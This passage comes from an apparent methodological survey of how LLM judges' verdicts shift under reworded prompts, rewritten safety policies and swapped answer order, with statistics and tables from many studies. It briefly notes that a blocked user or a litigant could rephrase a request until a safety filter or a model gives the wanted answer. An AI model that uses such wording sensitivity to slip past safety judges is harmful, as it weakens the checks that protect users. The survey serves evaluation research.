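Quadratically weighted kappa counts a change of four points 16 times as much as a change of one. In the coherence task, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave 84.8% of summaries the same score under both wordings, but its weighted kappa was 0.941 because large changes were rare. Exact match is the better measure when a particular score triggers an action, such as rejecting everything below 4, while weighted kappa is better when scores feed into an average. Neither measure removes the judge's own noise, so a tester should calculate the same measure for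 repeated runs.

A verdict on a five-point scale also has more ways to change than a YES or NO verdict. To compare the two, Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped scores of 4 and 5 as "high" and scores of 1 to 3 as "low", which removed nearly three fifths of the loss on coherence. The result depends on the cutoff, because a change from 4 to 5 no longer counts but a change from 3 to 4 still counts in full.

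Researchers differ on what counts as a match. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) let judges say that one answer was better or much better than the other, and counted two verdicts as consistent if both favoured the same answer, even if they differed in strength. Ayyagari counts even a change from a win to a tie as a full flip. The same set of verdicts could look much steadier under Zhao and colleagues' rule.

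Some runs produce no usable verdict, and how these are counted can matter more than the choice of formula. In Weng and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash returned badly formatted output for 153 of the rewritten policies. Its excess flip rate was 7.6% with those left out and 26.6% with each counted as a flip. Bellibatlu and colleagues count unreadable output as disagreement but leave out refusals, since a judge that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect agreement score.

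Leaving refusals out can also skew the score, because rewording can itself cause a refusal and the remaining cases may not be typical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of its calls on a set of medical search results. Its agreement across wordings could have been anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on what it would have answered in those calls.

### One rewording or many

The flip rate described so far compares two versions of a case. A tester with many versions can also measure the share of cases whose verdict changes in at least one of them, which can be much larger. If each case had ten rewordings, and each rewording had an independent 10% chance of flipping the original verdict, the probability of at least one flip would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

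Flips on the same case aren't independent, because a close case is likely to flip under several rewordings and a clear one under none. The average flip rate doesn't show how many cases are vulnerable. If each of ten rewordings flips 10% of the cases, the share that flips at least once could be anywhere from 10%, if the same cases flip every time, to 100%, if each rewording flips different ones.

In Ayyagari's data, which come from identical reruns rather than rewordings, two runs disagreed 4.94% of the time on average, and the verdict changed at least once in ten runs for 12.5% of comparisons. If every comparison had been equally likely to change, that share would have been about 23%. It was smaller because the disagreement was concentrated in the close comparisons.

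Papers also use "flip rate" for different quantities. Suppose ten runs on one case give seven YES verdicts and three NO verdicts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs outside the commonest verdict (Yagubyan) | 1 − 7/10 | 30% |
| Share of pairs of runs that disagree (Ayyagari) | 21/45 | 47% |
| Whether the verdict ever changed | At least one YES and one NO | Yes |

The share of cases whose verdict ever changes grows as the tester adds runs or versions, while the expected disagreement between two randomly chosen runs stays the same. "Ever changed" figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of runs. The average disagreement between two runs is the right measure for a company that will choose one wording and keep it. For a safety filter, the chance of any flip may matter more, because someone whose request is blocked can rephrase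 it and try again.

### Flips that cancel in an average

A change in an average score gives a lower limit on the flip rate. If u is the share of cases that move from YES to NO and d is the share that move from NO to YES, the flip rate is u + d. The overall share of YES verdicts changes by |d − u|, which can't be larger than u + d. For example, if 12 of 100 verdicts change from YES to NO and 9 change from NO to YES, the flip rate is 21%, but the YES share falls by only three points. Someone who saw only the averages could infer only that at least 3% of verdicts flipped.

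On a scale from 1 to 5, a single flip can change a score by up to four points, so the average can move by up to four times the flip rate. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 limits the change in the average to the flip rate.

Counting flips in each direction separately shows whether they cancel out. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) gave judges clean and noisy copies of the same text and asked whether the text was biased, and in which direction. It counted changes from neutral to biased separately from changes from biased to neutral, then tested whether the two were equally common. If fifteen passages changed each way, the number called biased would stay the same. If twenty-eight changed from neutral to biased and two changed the other way, the flip rate would be the same, but noise would have made the judge find more bias. When two answers swap places, the direction of a flip can also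 show which position the judge favours.

Two judges with similar flip rates can still differ in how steady their rankings are. In Ayyagari's ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro always placed the same three models in its top three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same average flip rate on that benchmark, 5.16% compared with Gemini's 4.94%, but its top three differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs.

### How much a set of cases can establish

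A flip rate from a limited set of cases is an estimate. If a judge's true flip rate is 6%, a test of 50 cases will produce no flips about 5% of the time. Testers usually express this uncertainty as an interval, often calculated with the bootstrap. With 250 cases, the tester draws 250 at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the flip rate. The tester repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval.

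To estimate the standard error by resampling, the tester has to draw whole cases with all their verdicts, because paraphrases of one case aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason. Suppose a test has 20 cases with ten paraphrases each. If the paraphrases of each case tend to flip together, the test has only about 20 independent observations, and treating them as 200 makes the standard error about three times too small. Miller found an error of this size on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when each question counted as independent and 1.34 when questions about the same passage were grouped.

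Cases may also belong to larger groups. The 250 relevance items used by Bellibatlu and colleagues, for example, come from only 50 search topics. When the researchers repeated the bootstrap by drawing whole topics, the intervals barely widened.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models from eight vendors, including seven from Alibaba. Related models can share a weakness, so those seven do not provide independent evidence about judges in general. Grouping the judges by vendor made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. The average loss from rewording exceeded a threshold of 0.02 on all four tasks when the judges were treated as independent, but on only two when they were grouped by vendor.

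The threshold is necessary because any difference between p and q produces a loss under the formula for the corrected score, and with enough cases even a trivial loss will differ significantly from zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters, though only after seeing the first judge's results. Weng and colleagues set their threshold at 5% in advance. Three of their four small judges had a statistically significant excess flip rate across the equivalent rewrites, but only Gemini 3 Flash's was above 5%.

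A result that isn't significant may just mean that the test was too small. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would probably find. By the usual convention, "probably" means 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. It equals

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, 87 results passed the 0.90 floor, but 36 of them were effects too small for the study to detect reliably. Those 36 are inconclusive about whether the judge is stable.

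A tester can use the same reasoning to plan the number of cases. Weng and colleagues give the formula

n ≥ (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / δ²

where p₀ is the jitter, δ is the excess flip rate to detect, and p₁ = p₀ + δ. With jitter of 5%, detecting an excess of five percentage points takes about 185 cases, and detecting three points takes 477. An excess of two points would take about 1,030. The formula treats the jitter as known, so a tester who has to estimate it may need more.

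Repeating the runs can't fully replace adding cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise due to which questions were sampled. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the first. In a worked example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and even unlimited repetition would lower it only to about 6.6.

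Wang and Miller both recommend comparing models on the same questions, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and taking the difference removes some of that shared variation. Similarly, a tester comparing the stability of two judges should give both the same cases and rewordings, and calculate the difference case by case.

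## What happens when the wording changes

Rewording a judge's instruction usually changes more verdicts than rerunning the judge on identical input. In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges and found that rewording added an average of about three disagreements per 100 cases when judges picked the more relevant of two passages, and about 18 when they rated a summary from 1 to 5. The effect varied about as much between judges as between tasks.

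### Results from 25 judges

The table gives each task's corrected score (agreement across wordings minus repeat agreement), averaged over the judges whose repeat agreement was at least 0.90.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges | Corrected score | Loss reliably above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality of a statement | YES or NO | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
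| Preference between two answers | A or B | 20 | −0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance of two passages | A or B | 24 | −0.034 | Not established |

The last column groups the judges by vendor. Preference narrowly missed statistical significance. Its p-value was 0.042, but it had to be below 0.025 because the study made four such tests. The evidence for relevance is weaker (p = 0.106), and 13 of its 24 individual results were too small for the study to detect reliably.

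These averages hide large differences between judges:

| Judge | Coherence | Factuality | Preference | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.062 | −0.016 | −0.019 | −0.012 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.072 | −0.044 | −0.015 | −0.014 |
| Mistral Medium | −0.086 | −0.092 | −0.069 | −0.060 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.206 | −0.044 | −0.081 | −0.058 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.298 | −0.100 | −0.027 | −0.058 |
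| Llama 4 Scout | −0.330 | −0.102 | −0.131 | −0.070 |

Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, gave the same coherence rating on 97.4% of summaries when it was given the identical prompt twice, but on only 64.4% when the wording changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the smallest drop on coherence, from 90.2% to 84.0%, partly because its agreement on identical prompts was lower to begin with. Mistral Medium gave the same rating under both wordings more often than Gemini, on 89.2% of summaries. On this evidence, Mistral Medium is the better choice for someone who wants the fewest changed ratings, whatever the cause.

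Newer models weren't always steadier. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost far less than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Llama 4 Scout lost about as much on coherence as the older Llama 3.1 8B (0.332).

The withdrawn first version of JudgeSense concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge, based on three judges, all from Anthropic, which happened to behave alike. The claim did not hold with 25 judges. The steadiest and least steady judges differed by 0.270 on coherence, whereas a typical judge's scores on its best and worst tasks differed by 0.146. The larger study is still limited because it includes no OpenAI model, uses only English prompts, and ran all but one of the judges at temperature zero.

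### Why ratings change more than choices

Most disagreements on coherence were moves of a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to "high" and "low", only moves across the line between 3 and 4 still counted, so the average loss fell 59%, from 0.181 to 0.074.

With two labels, coherence still has the largest loss of the four tasks, but that loss is about 1.3 times the loss on factuality instead of three times. A team whose judge rates on a five-point scale should still expect the larger gap.

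The comparison may also overstate reliability on tasks with two verdicts. If a new wording makes a judge less confident in a YES but doesn't change its answer, the test records perfect agreement. A similar shift on a five-point scale could turn a 4 into a 3. The small loss on relevance could therefore mean that judges are consistent when they compare passages, or that a choice between A and B is too coarse to reveal the shift.

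Coherence was also the task where judges agreed least with people. Only 6 of the 25 judges matched the human rating on more than 40% of summaries, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched on 34.8%. The human rating is a rounded average of three people's ratings, so many summaries probably fall near the border between two scores, where a small effect from the wording is enough to change the judge's score.

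### Model size and the agent harness

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that size did not predict stability within Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. On factuality, the models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044. On relevance, they lost 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036, so the middle model did best and the largest did worst.

That conclusion applies to the corrected score. Without the correction, larger models gave the same verdict under both wordings more often on all four tasks. On factuality, for example, this agreement rose with model size from 0.852 to 0.888 to 0.952. Repeat agreement rose almost as much, from 0.912 to 0.930 to 0.996, so subtracting it removed most of the improvement. The larger models were steadier mainly because their verdicts were less noisy, and their remaining sensitivity to wording was easier to see.

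Part of that noise was bad formatting. The smallest model gave unreadable output on 11.2% of its attempts at the preference task, while the largest gave none. The models can't be compared on coherence, because the two smaller ones repeated themselves too rarely for their scores to mean much.

Running a judge inside an agent harness, by contrast, increased noise. Claude Haiku 4.5's misleading improvement on coherence recurred on the other three tasks. Its corrected losses shrank by 40% to 86%, including a drop from 0.081 to 0.012 on preference, but its verdicts under the two wordings matched less often than before on every task. Its repeat agreement fell below the 0.90 minimum on three of the four tasks.

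The extra noise appeared mostly in the coherence ratings. Later versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, run through the same harness, repeated their factuality verdicts 97% and 99% of the time but their coherence ratings only 62% and 85% of the time. The harness both grouped the items and controlled the temperature, so the experiment can't show which caused the extra noise. A developer who plans to run a judge inside a harness should test it in that harness.

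### Rewording the answer

JudgeSense rewords the instruction, whereas Dev and colleagues used their Judge Reliability Harness to reword the answers being judged and change their layout. They tested four judges on Persuade, a set of student essays graded from 1 to 6, and on HarmBench and Fortress, where the judge mostly decides yes or no about harmful content. The scores below are the percentage of grades that matched the expected grade, averaged over all the harness's tests, so they reflect both stability and accuracy.

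| Judge | Persuade | HarmBench | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3 | 60.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 62.3 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6 | 73.9 | 78.8 |

On a fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, the harness changed what AI agents did in 32 records instead of rewording the records. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each graded 90.6% of these correctly, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded 81.3% correctly. Opus missed 5 of 16 inserted violations, whereas Gemini rejected 4 of 16 records that the harness had changed to comply with the rules.

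Dev and colleagues conclude that changes to layout, such as blank lines and indentation, lower the scores more than paraphrasing does. Their figures, averaged over the four judges, support this on only two of the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Exact duplicates | Paraphrases | Three layout tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 37.5 | 60.0 | 35.0 to 52.5 |
| HarmBench | 68.2 | 71.7 | 50.0 to 61.7 |
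| Fortress | 83.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 to 82.5 |

On Fortress, the judges scored much lower on paraphrases than on any layout test, and 26 points lower than on exact duplicates of the original answers. This is the clearest case of harm from paraphrasing, though some of the gap could come from paraphrases that changed the answer's meaning. On Persuade, the judges did better on paraphrases than on unchanged essays, which is hard to explain as an effect of wording. Each test there used about ten essays, so a single essay could move a judge's score by ten points.

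The Persuade result also depends on the measure. Judges gave paraphrased essays the exact expected grade more often, but their misses were larger, with an average error across all essays of 0.95 points, compared with 0.50 and 0.68 on two of the three layout tests.

Some statements in the paper conflict with its tables. According to the text, the lowest paraphrase score was 40%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro on Persuade. In the tables, no judge scored below 50% on the Persuade paraphrases, and the 40% score is on Fortress. The text does name the correct judge, because no judge other than Gemini scored below 50% on any Fortress test. The paper also describes ten samples per test on HarmBench, but scores such as 53.33% are impossible with ten samples and would fit fifteen.

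More seriously, the correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 quoted in the text, between the judges' essay grades and the expected ones, come from a separate test in which a model wrote new essays to fit each grade. When the judges graded paraphrases of the students' essays, the correlation was 0.96 for GPT-4o but only 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Rewriting a safety policy

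Weng and colleagues rewrote their safety policy in three ways that preserved its meaning. They changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions from individual rules into a section at the front. For instance, a tester could split "Agents must not delete files unless the user has asked" into a plain prohibition and an exception listed at the front. The figures are excess flip rates.

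| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on most of the small judges. The paper gives 9.1% as the highest excess flip rate for an equivalent rewrite, but its results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash when only the sentence structure changed. The result for GPT-5.6-sol is encouraging, but it was the only large model in the test, so the result is weak evidence about large models in general.

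In one case, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge still called the record UNSAFE under the original policy, and did so again in all three repeat runs. When the policy's exceptions were moved to the front, it answered SAFE, although none applied. Weng and colleagues rightly present this as a measurement failure, but the new verdict seems correct. A flip shows that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, and the wrong one may be the original.

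In Weng and colleagues' tests, switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed several times more verdicts than any equivalent rewrite did. These results don't support their claim that judges react to harmless rewrites and to real changes in the policy with "comparable strength". The judges do distinguish the two kinds of change, but imperfectly, and even a few wrong reversals per hundred cases can be serious for a safety filter.

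A judge's stability under one policy is a poor predictor of its stability under another. Among the four small judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate under the first policy and the highest under a second policy that was organised differently. The judges also flipped on mostly different cases. Of the cases that flipped for either of two judges, fewer than 20% flipped for both, so a shared set of badly written cases doesn't explain most of the flips.

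Even text with no bearing on safety affected some verdicts. Adding version numbers and notes about review committees to the policy changed 2.5% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts and 10.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's. These rates include ordinary noise, which was 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, but most of the changes went from SAFE to UNSAFE, possibly because the official-looking details made the policy seem stricter.

### Larger changes to the instruction

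Yagubyan tested two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on pairs of strong answers to 29 questions. In the main experiment, each judge compared each pair fifty times at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. The rate varied widely between questions. GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on 10 of them, but on one question its most common verdict accounted for only 44% of the runs.

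Yagubyan also tried a second prompt on ten of the questions, with twenty runs of each prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. Random variation probably explains only one or two of the five, since in the main data a majority of twenty runs matched the majority of all fifty runs about 97% of the time.

Still, the sample is tiny. A standard 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 20 is about 11% to 47%, and even that is too narrow because both judges saw the same questions. The judges also came from the same company. Yagubyan calls the prompts semantically equivalent, but the second added step-by-step instructions, which can change how a model reaches its verdict as well as how it reads the question.

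Besides rerunning GPT-4.1 unchanged, Yorke varied the criteria, the output format and the framing of the task. In one version, Yorke had the judge give a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. The share of questions whose outcome changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than with repetition alone, while the overall score fell by only 4.09 points. Because this version removed some of the judge's guidance, it doesn't test equivalent wordings.

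Changing the prompt's format does not always change many labels. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B labelled 300 conversations under two prompts, the second of which asked it to give its reasoning before the verdict and use a different output format. It gave 92% of the conversations the same label both times. Its agreement with other judges was lower, at 77% to 90%, so replacing the judge would have changed more labels than replacing the prompt. Each prompt was run only once, so we can't tell how many of the changes were noise.

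Wording can also affect which model wins a comparison. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested several families of judges with paraphrases that had passed an equivalence check, and found that some rewordings reversed the ranking of the models being compared. The judges' verdicts varied more across wordings than human annotators' verdicts did in an accompanying study. Leaderboards usually rely on a single prompt, so their rankings may depend on how it is worded.

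### Asking what a legal term means

American courts often interpret a contract or statute by asking how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. In a dispute over whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping", the federal judge Kevin Newsom consulted language models and argued that they could help. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by asking 15 models whether the policy covered a loss in each of 138 invented insurance disputes, using nine forms of the question.

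Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only 9 produced the same decision under all nine forms. This exaggerates the effect of ordinary rewording, because several forms used negation, such as "do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered by the insurance", which people also find hard. A model that answers yes to everything would also look inconsistent, because yes means "covered" in some forms and "not covered" in others.

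Answers to the plain question ending "yes or no?" and its reversal, "no or yes?", differed least often from a model's majority decision, in 9% and 13% of cases. When the question asked whether the model disagreed that the person was covered, the answer differed in 61% of cases. Even without the four most disruptive forms of the question, answers to the remaining five agreed in only 33% of cases.

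Most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and all are now old. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same decision under at least seven of the nine forms in 125 of the 138 disputes. Under the plain question, a rule based on GPT-4's probabilities for yes and no matched the majority of human respondents 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have matched 61%. Purushothama and colleagues consider this too unreliable for court. They also warn that a party to a case could keep rephrasing the question until the model gave the desired answer. One favourable wording is enough, so this risk doesn't depend on the average flip rate.

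### How much comes from rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in language models comes from the way researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using twelve prompt templates. Common scoring programs look for an answer in a fixed format, so they can mark "fifty years" as partly wrong when the reference answer is "50 years". For multiple-choice questions, they often ignore the written answer and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option.

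Replacing these programs with a language model as judge made the results much steadier. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A careful scoring program could do as well as a judge. On mathematics problems, where the program recognised equivalent expressions, the rankings were already stable without one.

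Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this does not measure how sensitive the judge itself is to wording. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions given to the models under test, but they did not compare different wordings of the judge's instruction. Their judge's task was also easy, because it was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the model's answer matched it, whereas a judge of coherence or safety has no correct answer to compare against.

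Some variation in the models under test remained even with better scoring. Three students checked answers to 50 questions from each set. By their majority decisions, correctness changed under at least one of the twelve templates for 27% of the questions, and for 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Average accuracy hardly moved because gains and losses largely cancelled out.

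The objection applies to parts of JudgeSense, which uses a strict program to read the judges' verdicts and counts unreadable output as disagreement. On relevance, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output was unreadable 32.7% of the time under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other, so its apparent loss of 0.158 reflects formatting more than judgment. Bellibatlu and colleagues left that result out of their averages because Sonnet's repeat agreement was too low. But on coherence, no judge gave unreadable output more than 0.8% of the time, so rigid scoring can't explain the largest loss in the study.

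## What happens when two rival answers swap places

A judge that compares two answers has to read one of them first, and swapping them tests whether the order affects the verdict. The swap changes no words in either answer, so the tester doesn't have to write a paraphrase or confirm that it keeps the original meaning. In studies from 2023 to 2026, the share of verdicts that changed after a swap ranged from a few per cent to about 90%, depending on the judge, the criterion, how close the two answers were, and how the researchers counted ties.

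### The possible outcomes

A tester shows the judge answer X followed by answer Y, then shows the same answers with Y first. The prompt labels the first answer A and the second B, so the tester maps each verdict back to X or Y.

The counts in this table are invented and cover 100 pairs of answers.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | X wins twice | 34 |
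| B | A | Y wins twice | 26 |
| A | A | The first position wins twice | 15 |
| B | B | The second position wins twice | 5 |
| Tie | Tie | Tie in both orders | 8 |
| A or B | Tie | Tie in one order only | 6 |
| Tie | A or B | Tie in one order only | 6 |

If the judge picks the answer in the same position both times, it has reversed its preference. At least one of the two verdicts is then wrong, unless the answers are equally good and the judge had to pick one. A tie in only one order is also a flip, but a milder one, because the judge preferred at most one of the answers.

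A researcher could report any of these figures for the same 100 pairs:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals among all pairs | 20/100 | 20% |
| Reversals among pairs with a winner in both orders | 20/80 | 25% |
| All flips among all pairs | 32/100 | 32% |
| First position's share of the reversals | 15/20 | 75% |

The last figure gives the direction of the reversals but not how common they are. In *BayesJudge*, which presents a statistical method for combining human and model verdicts, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested two judges on 1,000 pairs of news summaries from SummEval. Among the pairs whose verdict changed when the order was swapped, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second in 83.0% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87.4%. The shares of all 1,000 pairs were much further apart, at 27.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 79.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

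### The MT-Bench finding of 2023

The swap test became widely known through MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chatbots. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
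| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

All three judges that Zheng and colleagues tested leaned towards the first answer, but Claude-v1 was partly responding to the name "Assistant A". When they renamed the assistants, the share of cases in which Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders rose to 56.2%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first. An ordinary swap test can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of position, because the first answer is always labelled "Assistant A".

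Zheng and colleagues warned that the test was hard because the two answers came from the same model and even people sometimes couldn't tell which was better. The figures therefore show how three old judges did on pairs of answers unusually close in quality.

### Four judges on summaries of equal length

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. At first the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons, so the researchers had the models revise their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, which cut the longer summary's share of wins to about 57%. They then gave each judge 1,200 pairs in both orders and required it to pick a winner.

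They also varied whether the article came before or after the two summaries. The table shows the percentage of all pairs in which the same position won twice. The two figures for each layout add up to the flip rate.

| Judge | Article first: first position | Article first: second position | Summaries first: first position | Summaries first: second position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
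| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

The flip rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b with the summaries first to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, although GPT-OSS-120b did so by only one percentage point with the summaries first. Moving the article changed whether the judge favoured the first or second summary, except for GPT-4o-mini. A judge that favours the first answer with one prompt may therefore not do so when a developer rearranges that prompt.

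Some of these flips would have happened without a swap. Zarei and colleagues ran the summaries-first test three times on 50 of the articles. Between two identical runs, GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts and GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9%. On the same articles, swapping reversed 45% to 47% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, so almost all of its flips were due to order. Swapping reversed 21% to 26% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts, so order accounts for only 6 to 11 percentage points.

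The verdicts that stayed the same after the swap rarely contradicted one another. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers one summary to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Among sets of three summaries where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for every pair, at most 1.7% contained a cycle. But few sets met that condition. DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first produced only 117 of a possible 800.

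### What allowing an "Equal" verdict did

A judge that has to pick a winner may choose by position when it detects no difference between the answers. Zarei and colleagues found that allowing ties reduced reversals in seven of the eight combinations but increased total flips in six, because the judges often called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but it called a tie in only one order on another 26.4%, so 39.2% of its verdicts flipped.

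DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never called a tie when the prompt allowed one, yet its reversals with the article first rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The new instruction had changed how it chose between the two summaries. GPT-4o-mini also called very few ties with the summaries first, but allowing ties changed 24.4% of its choices between A and B, while repeating either prompt changed no more than 2.6%. Testers who add a tie option therefore also change the wording, which can itself affect the judge's choices.

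The tie option worked better when the judges wrote notes on each summary separately and then compared the two on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The flip rate was 44% to 65% lower than when they judged the same four criteria without notes or ties. Much of the new agreement consisted of ties. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not check whether the ties were correct.

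The flip rate also depended on the criterion. With both changes in place, the median was 42.7% for informativeness and 4.0% for fluency. Two well-written summaries of equal length can easily tie on fluency but may report different facts, and the judge then has to decide which facts matter more.

### Advertisements and damaged answers

Larger judges also change their verdicts when the two answers swap places. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Each judge compared two copies of a chatbot's answer that contained the same advertisement in different places, then answered six questions, such as which copy read more smoothly and which it preferred overall.

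On average, 31.4% of verdicts flipped, and the steadiest judge flipped on 24.4%. The average was 28.9% with a label marking the advertisement as sponsored and 33.9% without it. The judges could call a tie, and a tie that became a win counted as a flip. The closest comparison in Zarei and colleagues' study is therefore the total flip rate with "Equal" allowed (31% to 70%), not the forced-choice rate (24% to 53%). Ai and colleagues ran each order once, so their figures include the judges' ordinary run-to-run variation.

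*BabelJudge* used pairs in which one answer was clearly better. It took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged them, for example by cutting off the end, changing numbers or removing names. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model in a compressed form.

| Language | Same verdict in both orders | Good answer's win rate when first, minus its win rate when second |
|---|---|---|
| English | 63% | +7 points |
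| Hindi | 67% | +9 points |
| Arabic | 64% | −4 points |
| Swahili | 48% | −8 points |

The judge changed its verdict on a third to a half of the pairs when the answers swapped places, yet the good answer's win rate moved by less than ten points. Most of the changes must have cancelled out, with some favouring the first position and others the second. With only ten original answers per language, the small overall preferences for one position could easily be due to chance.

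The judge preferred the good answer in 66% of the Swahili verdicts that named a winner, so the paper goes too far in likening the Swahili result to flipping a coin. On the paper's combined reliability score, Hindi gets 0.714 and Swahili gets 0.550. The gap is 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score, not the 23 points the paper describes.

### Separating a lean from scattered flips

Two judges can have the same flip rate for different reasons. One may consistently favour the answer in first position, while the other flips about equally in both directions. A simple model of paired comparisons distinguishes them using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of winning, 1 to about 73%, and 2 to about 88%.

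Let d be the difference in quality between X and Y as the judge sees it, and b the judge's lean towards the first position. The log-odds that X wins are

d + b when X comes first

d − b when X comes second

Suppose the log-odds that a judge picks answer X over its rival are d + b when X comes first and d − b when X comes second, where d measures the judge's preference for X and b its preference for the first position. Half the sum of the two log-odds is d, and half the difference is b. If X always comes first, the tester can learn only d + b, so a preference for X looks the same as a preference for the first position. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use this form in *DIAL*, a method for correcting model judges with a small number of human verdicts, and trace it to work by the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver in 1977.

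In Yagubyan's tests, the first answer won the majority of runs on 21 of 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and on 17 of 29 when GPT-4.1-mini was. Such counts measure a judge's bias toward a position only if the better answer was equally likely to appear first or second.

The model also gives a way to estimate the lean from a table of outcomes. Let p₁ be the probability that X wins when it comes first, and p₂ the probability that it wins when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, the first position wins twice with probability p₁(1 − p₂), and the second position wins twice with probability (1 − p₁)p₂. Dividing one by the other gives

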